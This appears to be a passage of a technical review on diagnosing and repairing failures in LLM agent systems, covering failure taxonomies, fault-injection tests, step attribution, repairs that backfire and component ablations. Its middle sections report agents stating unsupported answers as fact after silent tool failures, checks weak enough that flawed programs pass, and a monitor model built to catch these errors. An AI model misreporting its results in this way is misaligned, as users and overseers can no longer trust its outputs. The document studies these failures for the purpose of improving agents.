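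Sometimes two modules read the same thing differently. In AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, a model first writes a list of agents to recruit, using a fixed format. When *MASLab* (2025) ran AgentVerse with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting problems accounted for 57% of its failures on a maths benchmark. A program that can't read a list detects the problem at once and can request a new one. A difference in meaning is harder to spot. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, an agent in charge of Spotify requested an access token (a code that lets a program into an account) from its supervisor. The supervisor looked up the account passwords, and the system then used a password as the token. Both are strings of characters, so the Spotify agent may have been unable to tell them apart until the service rejected the password. The supervisor had better information, because it had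 searched a list of passwords.

Competing instructions in a shared context can keep an agent stuck even when it reasons correctly. In a run of AG2, a framework for agents that work by conversation, the model received a maths problem about making bows from ribbon that didn't say how much ribbon there was. It correctly answered that the problem could not be solved without more information. A second agent, standing in for the user, kept repeating the instruction to continue and put the answer in a box. The model repeated that it needed more information, but no instruction allowed it to stop. The database agent faced a similar conflict when its plan told it to look up a table name already in its memory. A developer can often find such conflicts before any run by reading the prompts together.

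A checker can approve a wrong result because its checks are too easy to pass. ChatDev simulates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. It produced a chess program that compiled and passed the review phases, although no check compared it with the rules of chess. MetaGPT, a similar system, tested its own chess program by confirming that pieces such as the knight and bishop could make legal moves. A program that let any piece move anywhere would pass such tests. The checker had enough information about chess to try an illegal move as well. An agent that receives a program marked as approved can't tell from the mark how thorough the check was.

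Finally, a loop can return an error to the agents as evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In the first round, most errors were individual mistakes in reasoning or understanding the question. In the second, after the agents had seen each other's answers, those mistakes became less common and premature agreement became more common. An agent's mistake can then come back to it in the other agents' answers, where it looks like independent support. A model's own past errors can mislead it in a similar way when they stay in its context. The agent in a debate can see that the others agree, but not whether they reached their answers separately, so it has to check the source material. Early agreement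 made this less likely. Debates in which the agents had agreed too soon were 2.8 times as likely to have agents ignore a tool's result later on as debates of the same length at the same stage.

A planner and the agents that carry out its plans can also repeat an error in a loop without correcting it. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), which examined 104 failed runs, found planners that assigned plausible steps the other agents had no way to carry out. Some planners then assigned the same failed step repeatedly until the run reached its attempt limit. These planners had received reports of the failures, so they could have detected the problem.

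### A controlled test of silent tool failures

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested how often agents accept bad input that nothing marks as bad. It used fault injection, which means deliberately inserting errors into a running system. Agents were given 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, each with a second route to the right answer in case a tool failed. The first time the agent made a particular call, the call failed in one of nine ways. Some faults, such as a locked database, cleared up half the time on a retry, while others, such as a file the agent had no permission to read, never did. Four models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V4, each did 525 runs with a planned fault. A separate model compared every final answer with the known correct answer.

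The agents gave the right answer in 46% of runs and admitted failure or gave no result in 37%. In the other 17%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. Better recovery didn't guarantee a low rate, since Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. The type of fault mattered more than the model:

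| Fault | Right answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows it should have. The agent added them correctly but didn't notice that the rest were missing, so it reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this error, because the agent invented nothing. Any module that used the total would have been even less likely to notice the missing data.

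Fault types also differ in which tools they affect and whether a retry can help, so the table alone doesn't show that the content of the response causes fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, changing only what the tool returned and keeping the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when they received partial data, 20% when they received an empty result and 16% when they received a refusal. This is good evidence that plausible but incomplete data causes fabrication. The agents also rarely checked such data. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once.

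When the agents didn't write out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17% to 26%, while the share of right answers stayed the same. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication to 14% overall but didn't reduce it when the data was partial, because the agents didn't notice that anything was missing.

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, a second, stronger model that follows the run once an error has appeared and can send the agent corrections. When the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main values appear in any tool output and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. The monitor then checks whether the agent answered the question in the task. If an answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once. With the monitor, right answers rose from 46% to 56% and fabrication fell from 17% to 11%. The code matters because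 in an earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, 39 of the 118 vetoes were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones.

The monitor made about six extra model calls per run, in addition to the agent's 11 steps. It was also a better model than any of the agents, so some of the gain may have come from its advice rather than its checks. It helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%. Most of those runs showed no error, so the monitor never intervened. A total calculated from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received, so the agent needs information from outside the faulty response to catch this kind of fault. For example, if the tool also reported how many rows the full table has, simple code could compare that number with the number of rows received.

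### MAST and the study of failed runs

Most research on agent failures works backwards from a failed run, rather than starting from a known error as fault injection does. The best-known example is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by Cemri and colleagues. Six experts read 150 runs from five systems and noted what went wrong, without preset categories. Three annotators then labelled 15 runs in rounds of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the category definitions after each round. In the final rounds, their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On two systems not used to develop the categories, it was 0.79.

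The current version covers 1,642 runs of seven systems, most of them labelled by OpenAI's o1 model alone. In a comparison with the experts, o1 found 77% of the labels that they had assigned, and 83% of its own labels matched theirs. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups:

| Group | Types of failure, with their share of all labels |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
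| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Checking the result (24%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In MAST, the failure types that most clearly involve one agent affecting another (withholding information and ignoring input) are among the rarest. The most common types (repeating steps and acting against one's own reasoning) can occur in an agent with a single module. MAST is therefore weaker evidence than its title suggests that multi-agent systems fail mainly because of links between agents. But annotators may have undercounted silent errors, which are the hardest to see.

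A system's design strongly affects which failures occur. On 100 programming tasks with the same Qwen model, ChatDev failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs and MetaGPT in 3, but MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 runs and ChatDev in 1. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that MAST gives developers no way to predict from a design which of the 14 failures to expect.

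Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two systems. In one of them, ChatDev, some agents had been ending discussions before their superiors agreed. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only superiors could end a discussion and the tester had to check unusual cases. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. It reached 40.6% with a new workflow, in which the agents kept revising the program until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review or they reached a maximum number of rounds. Those gains amount to three and five tasks, so they could be due to chance. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems on which ChatDev already scored about 90%, neither change added as much as two points.

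The AG2 experiment was larger, with 200 maths problems and six repetitions. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt that included a verification section raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it to only 85.5%, not a significant improvement. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from about 84% to 89%. It's unclear how much verification contributed to these gains. The new prompt also let the model answer "None" when a problem lacked necessary data, which would have ended the exchange about the ribbon. But the three-agent version had the same option and gained little with GPT-4, so the option can't fully explain the gains.

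These results support Cemri and colleagues' claim that a better design can improve a system without a better model. They don't show that changing the workflow is better than changing the prompt, and the researchers consider both insufficient.

### Taxonomies of debates and of modules

MAST covers everything from role descriptions to final checks, while Pitre and colleagues focused on what happens between agents during a debate. They ran 7,300 debates with open-weight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters and built their categories from the 3,211 that went beyond one round and ended with a wrong answer. The six main categories are reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination and the use of tools or evidence. In a recovery failure, the agents have a correction or better evidence available but don't correct the mistake. Annotators described 200 failed debates without seeing the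 categories, and 93% of the errors they identified fitted one of the detailed labels.

Zhu and colleagues' *AgentDebug*, first released in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sorts errors by module into memory, reflection, planning and action errors, with a fifth category for errors in the surrounding system. Failing to retrieve a fact is a memory error, misjudging progress is a reflection error, and running out of steps is a system error. This classification suits a single agent with several modules better than MAST does.

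The same event can get a different label in each taxonomy. Suppose an agent reads a correction from another agent but keeps following its old plan. In MAST, this counts as ignoring another agent's input. Pitre and colleagues would probably call it a recovery failure, and Zhu and colleagues a planning error. Each label suggests a different repair, such as changing how the agents communicate, adding a check before the final answer or improving the planner.

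AgentDebug examines each step for errors, looks for the one that led to the failure and gives the agent feedback about it. On annotated failures from household, shopping and general-assistant tasks, it identified that step 17% more accurately than the best alternative, and its feedback raised task success by a relative 26%.

### What a count of labels cannot show

An event that is common in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. More than 90% of the successful runs with the model Kimi-K2 contained repeated steps. Repetition is often sensible in this work because an agent may have to query the same measurement several times to see whether a repair has taken effect. A developer who looked only at failed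 runs might try to remove this useful behavior.

Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates for comparison and found at least one error in 91% of them:

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

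Reasoning errors therefore do not help predict whether a debate will fail. Persistent wrong framing, where the agents keep approaching the question wrongly, is a much better predictor. If half of all debates fail, 88% of those with this error fail.

Even a large difference doesn't establish a cause. If a debate ends with a wrong answer, nobody corrected the mistake, so a high rate of recovery failures is partly a matter of definition. The same is true of persistent wrong framing, since a group that still misunderstands the question at the end is very likely to get it wrong. Difficult tasks also make agents both repeat steps and fail, so repetition and failure would be correlated even if repetition did no harm.

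Cemri and colleagues call withholding information a critical error because it appeared almost exclusively in failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. But their percentages fit samples of only 20 failed ChatDev runs and 18 failed MetaGPT runs. If those are the sample sizes, the conclusion depends on one run from each system. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, but later contradict this by listing it among the errors that a system can recover from.

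The labels may also be unreliable. Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort 216 runs by type of behaviour, and the models chose the same category for only 67% of the runs (a kappa of 0.58). When the models only had to compare the final answers with the truth, they agreed on 94% (a kappa of 0.91).

Some methods try to find the step that decided the outcome instead of counting every error. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which derives rules from tool descriptions and company policies and checks every step of a failed run against them. A model then chooses the critical step from the resulting log. *Error Trace Regression* uses healthy runs as a reference and looks for the step where a failed run became abnormal. That step may come long before the visible failure, since a planning error at step 3 can corrupt memory and tool calls for the next fifty steps.

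A more direct test is to change only the suspected cause. Pitre and colleagues did this for some features of their debates by comparing different setups on the same questions. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require several facts. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Errors in using evidence were equally common in successful and failed debates, so counting labels would not have shown that access to evidence mattered so much.

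AgentDebug's feedback is a similar test for individual runs, but a second attempt sometimes succeeds anyway, so the fair comparison is with an equal number of retries without feedback. Even if a diagnosis is right, repairing the module that made the error may not help, because the other modules may have adapted to its faults.

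## Why can repairing the faulty module make the system worse?

To find out which module is responsible for a failure, a developer can replace one module's output with a correct one, rerun everything after it and measure how much the result improves. The developer then blames the module whose replacement helps most. But this test measures the benefit of a perfect output, and a real repair rarely makes a module perfect. It corrects some outputs and may introduce errors in others, and later modules may handle the new mix of correct and incorrect outputs less well than the old one.

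### Can a program find the faulty step?

Replacing and rerunning takes many model calls and requires a correct output for every module, so researchers have also asked models to read a log and name the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced a test of this called Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The model must find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours in total identifying these errors from the logs, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own answers.

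GPT-4o matched the experts' choice of responsible agent most often when it read the whole log at once (53.5%), and their choice of step most often when it read one step at a time (14.2%). A random guess would find the right step about 12% of the time. On logs of more than 90 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

The diagnoses were more useful taken together. For Magentic-One, every way of reading the logs correctly identified the web surfer as the agent that most often made the decisive error. A developer could reasonably start with that agent, even though most individual diagnoses were wrong about the step.

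Accuracy has since improved, though not enough to rely on. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which steps depend on which, then estimates how correcting each one would change the outcome. Across six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method found the step the experts had picked in 44.8% of short logs and 20.7% of long ones, compared with 27.7% and 13.5% when the same models read one step at a time. DCFA also uses the correct final answer, which a developer usually doesn't have when an agent fails in real use, and it predicts the effects of corrections without running them.

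In one of its cases, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a short program. The web surfer returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and the assistant made up an answer from them at step 12. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12, as the experts did, because by its assessment correcting either earlier step would reduce the damage but not fully prevent the failure. The case shows why the task is hard, since a less careful reader would probably stop at the first visible mistake.

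Newer models alone don't solve the problem. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna read logs one step at a time and found the right step in 16% to 32% of failures, depending on the set of logs.

A diagnosis that disagrees with the experts can still be useful, since a correction at any of several steps may save a run. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) therefore score the repair itself. They collected 62 failed runs in a simulated back office of an online shop and asked 13 models to choose one step in each run and a replacement action. A program restored the simulation to its state before that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue from there. This was done five times for each repair. As a control, they reran the agent from the same step with its original action.

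When the researchers picked a step at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of reruns still succeeded. After subtracting this control, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points, although none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. Corrections helped more at the step that most other models chose, where they raised success by 48 points, but corrections elsewhere still raised it by about 30.

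### A patch that harmed the router

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) diagnosed and then tried to repair an agent with four modules. A query rewriter restates the customer's request, a planner works out the intent and the relevant details, a router chooses a tool and fills in its inputs, and a response generator writes the reply. They used 500 tasks for diagnosis and 111 others to test repairs, all from the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated online shop.

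Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a reference output for every module. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each module's actual output with the reference and gave the error a severity *s* between 0 and 0.99. The failure index combines the four severities:

F = −Σ ln(1 − sᵢ)

A higher index is worse. A module that matches its reference adds nothing to the index, while a severity of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a severity of 0.95 adds 3.0, so one serious error outweighs several mild ones.

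With gpt-4o-mini, replacing the router's output with the reference lowered the index by 1.018 on average, compared with 0.817 for the planner, 0.589 for the response generator and 0.357 for the query rewriter. Replacing the router's output also gave the largest reduction with two other models and on a set of airline tasks. Part of each reduction is automatic, though, because using the reference as a module's output removes that module's own error from the index. The ranking therefore reflects both a module's own error and the damage it does to later modules.

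To repair the router, Yoon and Kim added five examples to its prompt, each with an input, the router's wrong output and the correct one. They chose the most severe errors and left the instructions unchanged. They then tried the same kind of patch on the other modules, one at a time.

| Agent's model | Test tasks | Change in index, router patched | Change in index, query rewriter patched | Correct tool chosen, before and after patching the router |
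|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 111 | +0.243 | −0.191 | 37.8% → 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32b | 49 | +0.683 | −0.659 | 44.9% → 24.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 111 | −0.013 | −0.402 | 42.3% → not reported |

Patching the router, the module with the most blame, made two of the three agents worse and left the third unchanged. Patching the query rewriter, which had the least blame, lowered the index for all three, which is an improvement. For gpt-4o-mini, the harm from the router patch is statistically significant, and so is the difference between the two patches. The improvement from the rewriter patch is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

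### Do later modules adapt to earlier mistakes?

Yoon and Kim explain the harm with a hypothesis they call the Linguistic Contract, in which each module adapts to the typical output of the module before it, including its characteristic errors. For example, if a planner often labels cancellations as modifications, the router may come to ignore the label and use the customer's own words. Correcting the planner then removes a pattern that the router depended on. They suggest that changing the query rewriter does less harm because it mostly affects wording, which later modules can tolerate, while changing the router affects which action the agent takes.

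The paper's results fit the simpler explanation that the patch made the router worse. With gpt-4o-mini, the router chose the correct tool in 42 of the 111 tasks before the patch and 37 after it. With Qwen3-32b, the number fell from 22 to 12 out of 49. The router makes this choice before the response generator runs, so a later module's adaptation can't explain the drop.

A rough calculation suggests that fewer correct tool choices account for about half of the harm with gpt-4o-mini. The index is 2.81 higher on average when the agent chooses the wrong tool, so a drop of 4.5 percentage points in correct choices would raise it by about 0.13, compared with the observed increase of 0.243. If the same 2.81 gap holds for Qwen3-32b, its larger drop in correct choices would account for more than four-fifths of the harm.

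The choice of examples may have made the system worse. All five showed the router picking the wrong tool, such as the one that changes the items in an order when the customer wanted to change the address. In the diagnosis tasks, gpt-4o-mini made this kind of mistake only 12 times in 500. Five examples of a rare mistake may have pushed the router towards unusual choices. Qwen3-32b received the same examples, so it was learning from another model's mistakes, and its performance fell the most.

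The other repairs don't establish why the system got worse. Supplying the router's correct output on the test tasks lowered the index by 2.007 for gpt-4o-mini and 1.795 for Llama 4 Scout. Some of that improvement is automatic, as in the diagnosis, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the response generator depends on the router's mistakes. Rewriting the router's instructions with GPT-5 and running the router on Gemini 2.5 Pro each made almost no difference. Yoon and Kim take this as evidence that only adding correction examples causes the harm. They are probably right, but a badly chosen set of examples would produce the same pattern.

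The measure of adaptation is the weakest part of the argument. Yoon and Kim give the router a corrected plan and compare a run in which it responds to that plan with one in which its old output stays in place. If the index is clearly lower when the router responds, they count it as a "compensator" on that task. The compensator rate was 98.2% for gpt-4o-mini, 96.0% for Qwen3-32b and 0% for Llama 4 Scout. The patch did harm with the two models that had high rates, but not with Llama 4 Scout.

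A module that does better with a better plan is working as intended. If a module depends on earlier errors, the outcome should instead get worse when it responds to corrected input. With gpt-4o-mini, that happened to the router on 2 of the 500 diagnosis tasks and to the planner on 40. The measure also comes from the same replacements as the diagnosis, and Yoon and Kim acknowledge that they need an independent one. Three models are also too few to establish a trend.

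The experiment also stops after the agent's first action, so it doesn't show whether the patch changed how many customers got what they asked for. An agent that begins with the wrong tool may recover on a later turn. There is reasonably good evidence that five examples can harm the module they should help, but not that the harm comes from later modules' adaptation.

### Earlier evidence of repairs that backfire

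Long before language-model agents existed, engineers had described cases where improving one part of a system made the whole system perform worse. Some research, such as *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), nevertheless assumes for the sake of analysis that a system's performance never falls when one of its modules improves.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), which draws on experience at Google, summarises a problem with machine-learning systems as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". An engineer can improve one part of a conventional program without disturbing the rest because the program has a specification. This is harder with a machine-learning model, which adjusts to whatever data it receives. Its inputs become entangled, so changing one can change how the model uses the others.

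In one of their examples, a model receives a badly calibrated signal from another system, such as a score that is always too high. Training fits the model to this bias. If the owners of the other system correct the score without warning, the model gets worse even though its input is now right. Sculley and colleagues also describe chains of models in which each learns to correct the one before it. These can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate harms the system. In both cases, the adaptation comes from training, which fits each model to another's output. The modules in Yoon and Kim's agent are all calls to the same general-purpose model, so any adaptation would have to come from the wording of the prompts.

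In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) measured how repairs affected an image-captioning system. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model turns them into possible captions without access to the image, and a reranker chooses the best one. Online workers corrected one component's output at a time, and the researchers reran the rest of the system on 1,000 images.

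One image showed a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector's list wrongly included a computer, and when workers removed it, the caption got worse. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and generated a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues call this a non-monotonic error, in which a better intermediate result leads to a worse final one.

Such cases were exceptions. Before any repair, 57.8% of captions were satisfactory. The share rose to 68.0% when workers corrected the detector, 59.3% when they corrected the language model and 73.6% when they corrected the reranker. Correcting only the activities in the detector's list lowered the share slightly, to 57.1%. Making every correction raised it to 86.9%, a gain of 29.1 points, close to the 27.5-point sum of the three components' separate gains. In this system, a developer could have repaired the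 components one by one without much risk. Measuring the effect of each repair was still worthwhile, because the system's designers had expected the detector to be the best place to start, and correcting the reranker helped more.

A change that makes one model better on its own test can make a later model worse, even after the later model is retrained. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this a self-defeating improvement in *Fixes That Fail*. They found it in a system for self-driving cars, in which one model estimates distances from a pair of images and two others use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians.

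A new distance model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but car detection got slightly worse because the model was better at short range and worse at long range, where most of the cars were. With one type of detector, the score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100. The same detector scored 68.1 with perfect distances, so partly improving the first module can do harm even when perfecting it would help greatly.

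Pedestrian detection got worse for a different reason. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new distance model was better, yet one detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6. Its training had also included distant pedestrians, for whom the new model's distances were noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector on nearby pedestrians alone, it scored 34.2 with the new distance model and 30.5 with the old one. Changing both the distance model and the training data therefore returned this detector almost exactly to its original score. A second type of detector improved on its original score.

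### A worked example

Making one module more accurate can make the whole system less accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 customer requests are for refunds and 40 are for exchanges. A router labels each request, and a second module acts on the label.

The original router overuses the label "refund". It gives this label to all 60 refund requests and to 30 of the 40 exchange requests, so it is right 70% of the time. Its "exchange" labels are always right. The second module's instructions reflect this pattern. It accepts the label "exchange" without checking, but when it receives the label "refund", it rereads the request and gets the answer right 95% of the time. The final accuracy is 95.5%, because all 10 requests labeled "exchange" are handled correctly, as are 95% of the other 90.

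A developer then repairs the router so that it labels 90% of each kind of request correctly. It now labels 36 exchange requests and 6 refund requests as "exchange". The second module still accepts this label without rereading the request, so it gets those 6 wrong. It rereads the remaining 58 requests and gets about 55 right, for a final accuracy of 91.1%.

| Router | Router's accuracy | Final accuracy, second module unchanged | Final accuracy, second module rereads everything |
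|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Repaired | 90% | 91.1% | 95% |
| Perfect | 100% | 97% | 95% |

If *c* is the number of correct "exchange" labels and *w* the number of wrong ones, the final accuracy with the second module unchanged is:

accuracy (%) = 95 + 0.05*c* − 0.95*w*

A wrong "exchange" label hurts the system 19 times as much as a correct one helps it. Nothing catches a wrong label, while rereading would nearly always have given the right answer without the correct one. The repair added 26 correct labels and 6 wrong ones, so the system got worse. The router's overall accuracy doesn't show this, because it counts a missed "exchange" label and a wrong one equally.

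Telling the second module to reread every request brings accuracy back up to 95%, still slightly below the original. If the module can only trust each label or reread the request, 95% is the best it can do with the repaired router, so the repair is a self-defeating improvement in Wu and colleagues' sense. The original router made more mistakes, but they were all of one kind, so one label was completely reliable.

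The usual way of assigning blame would not have revealed this. Replacing the router's labels with perfect ones raises final accuracy to 97%, which suggests that the router is worth repairing. A developer would better predict the effect of a repair by inserting labels with the errors that the repaired router is likely to make. Nushi and colleagues similarly suggest simulating an imperfect repair by applying only some of the human corrections.

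### Testing the repair on the agent that will use it

A plausible correction can replace an action that was already right. In one of Canale and Soulis's failed runs, the agent had issued all the correct refunds but had not sent the customer a satisfactory email. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the last refund as the error and changed it from €2.66 to €12.26. All five reruns with this change failed, whereas three of five succeeded when the agent repeated its original action from the same point. Seven other models corrected the email instead, and all of their reruns succeeded.

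A repair that works for one model may also be the wrong choice for another. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, took failed runs and a fixed list of corrections to single steps, then measured how often each correction led to success. In one household task from ALFWorld, the best correction for an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B was to go to the fridge at the start. The larger Qwen2.5-14B already succeeded from the start without a correction, so the same action was most useful to it at step 20.

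On 60 ALFWorld failures, choosing corrections by how well they worked in reruns of the 14B model, rather than in reruns of the 7B agent itself, lowered the agent's success rate by 25 percentage points. Twenty reruns of the 14B model per correction were no more useful for this choice than two reruns of the agent. The loss was much smaller in other settings, at 0.07 on WebShop's reward scale of 0 to 1 and 3 points on a successor to τ-bench, where careful selection gained only 10 points over a random choice.

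Retraining an agent can make its old test results misleading too. Liao and Liang trained the 7B agent on corrections that had worked, then used the new version to choose corrections for the old one. The old agent's success rate was 55 to 60 points lower than when they chose corrections using its own reruns. The new version could often succeed whichever correction it received, so its results were a poor guide to which ones the old agent needed.

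Repairs that are safe individually should also be tested together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of fake medical images that revises itself in rounds. In one round, it accepted seven changes at once, each of which had passed as safe on its own. Afterwards, it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, whereas it had previously done better on fakes than on real images. Ten further rounds did not undo the damage.

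## What happens when components are switched on and off in every combination?

Ablation, the usual test of a component, has the same weakness as testing repairs one at a time. A developer removes one component, keeps everything else the same and reruns the tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the result applies only to the configuration the developer started with. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look useless, although removing both would break the agent. If two components interfere with each other, removing either one helps, and a developer may drop both when dropping one would have been enough.

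A full factorial experiment tests every combination of components switched on and off. Three components have 8 combinations, five have 32 and ten have 1,024, which is why few researchers have tested more than five.

### What a single removal misses

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent built on GPT-5.2 that translates textbook theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The study ran the agent on 400 theorems with all eight combinations of three tools: the Lean compiler, which reports errors in the code; a search for the names and definitions in Lean's library; and a smaller specialised model that writes a first draft. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models judged that it meant the same as the original.

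| Other tools | Faithful translations, no compiler | Faithful translations, with compiler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Search | 33.0% | 62.0% |
| Drafts | 24.5% | 58.75% |
| Search and drafts | 36.0% | 60.5% |

Search raises the rate by about 12 points in an agent without the compiler, but removing it from the full agent lowers the rate by less than two. The likely reason is that the compiler's error messages already show which names don't exist. An ordinary ablation, which only removes components from the full agent, would therefore suggest that search hardly matters. An interaction is the difference between a component's effect when another is present and its effect when the other is absent. For search and the compiler, it is about −11 points. Drafts raise the rate by about four points when the compiler is absent and lower it by two when the compiler is present.

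The full agent did slightly worse than the agent with only search and the compiler, but the difference is six theorems out of 400 and could easily be chance. Without drafts, adding search also cut compiler calls by 30%, a benefit that the success rate doesn't measure.

### Five blocks of instructions in 32 combinations

Liu's experiment is the largest of this kind on agent scaffolds. Its five components, including the planning block from the first section, are all blocks of prompt text. The tool block defines three commands, for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer. The structured-reasoning block instructs the model to write down its evidence, the gaps and the next step. The reflection block instructs it to judge its progress after each observation. The memory block instructs it to keep track of facts and searches, but there is no separate store for them.

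Liu used two benchmarks, HotpotQA and GSM8K. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and answers receive an F1 score from 0 to 1 for how well their words overlap with those of the correct answer. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, marked right or wrong. Liu tested each combination on 100 questions, with at most four steps per question. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Liu also repeated some of the combinations on HotpotQA with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run.

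| Components | HotpotQA F1, one seed | HotpotQA F1, ten seeds | GSM8K accuracy, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.22 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.33 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.43 |
| Tools, memory, reasoning, reflection | 0.213 | not reported | 0.42 |
| Planning, tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 | not reported |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.24 |

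On HotpotQA, an agent with only tools outscored one with all five components in eight of ten seeds, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.023). Adding the other four components to tools lowered the score by 24%. Liu reports a 32% degradation, but that figure is the tools-only agent's lead as a percentage of the full set's score. On GSM8K, the best combination had three components, and its lead over the full set was also statistically significant. Planning accounts for nearly all of that gap, since the full set without planning scored 0.42.

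Liu examined 19 HotpotQA questions that the agent answered well with tools alone and badly with all components switched on. No single component caused all the failures. Planning disrupted 84% of the questions, memory and reflection 68% each, and structured reasoning 58%. On 13 of the 19, adding some components to the tools caused a failure, but adding at least one other did not. On four, adding any component caused a failure, and on the remaining two, tools alone barely succeeded.

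These questions are a selected group, though. Any two agents whose answers are somewhat random will each solve questions that the other fails, and Liu does not count the questions that only the full set solved. Without that count, the 19 show how varied the failures are, but not how many of them the extra components caused.

### How a Shapley value is computed

To sum up each component's contribution in one number, Liu used the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine adding the components one at a time in some order and noting how much the score changes when a given component joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. As a formula, for component *i* among *n* components:

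φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other components, v(S) is the score with only that set switched on, and |S| is the number of components in it. The fraction is the share of orderings of the components in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. *Compositional RL* (2026) lists four properties that only this rule combines: the values add up to what the full set achieves, interchangeable components get equal credit, a component that never changes the score gets zero, and the values add when scores from different tests are added.

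With five components there is a shortcut. Average the component's effect separately for each number of components already present, then average the five results. This is the calculation for planning, from Liu's single-seed HotpotQA scores:

| Components already present | Average change in F1 from adding planning |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.037 |
| 1 | −0.058 |
| 2 | −0.032 |
| 3 | −0.017 |
| 4 | −0.003 |
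| Shapley value | −0.029 |

Adding planning lowered the score in 15 of the 16 possible places. The values for all five components are:

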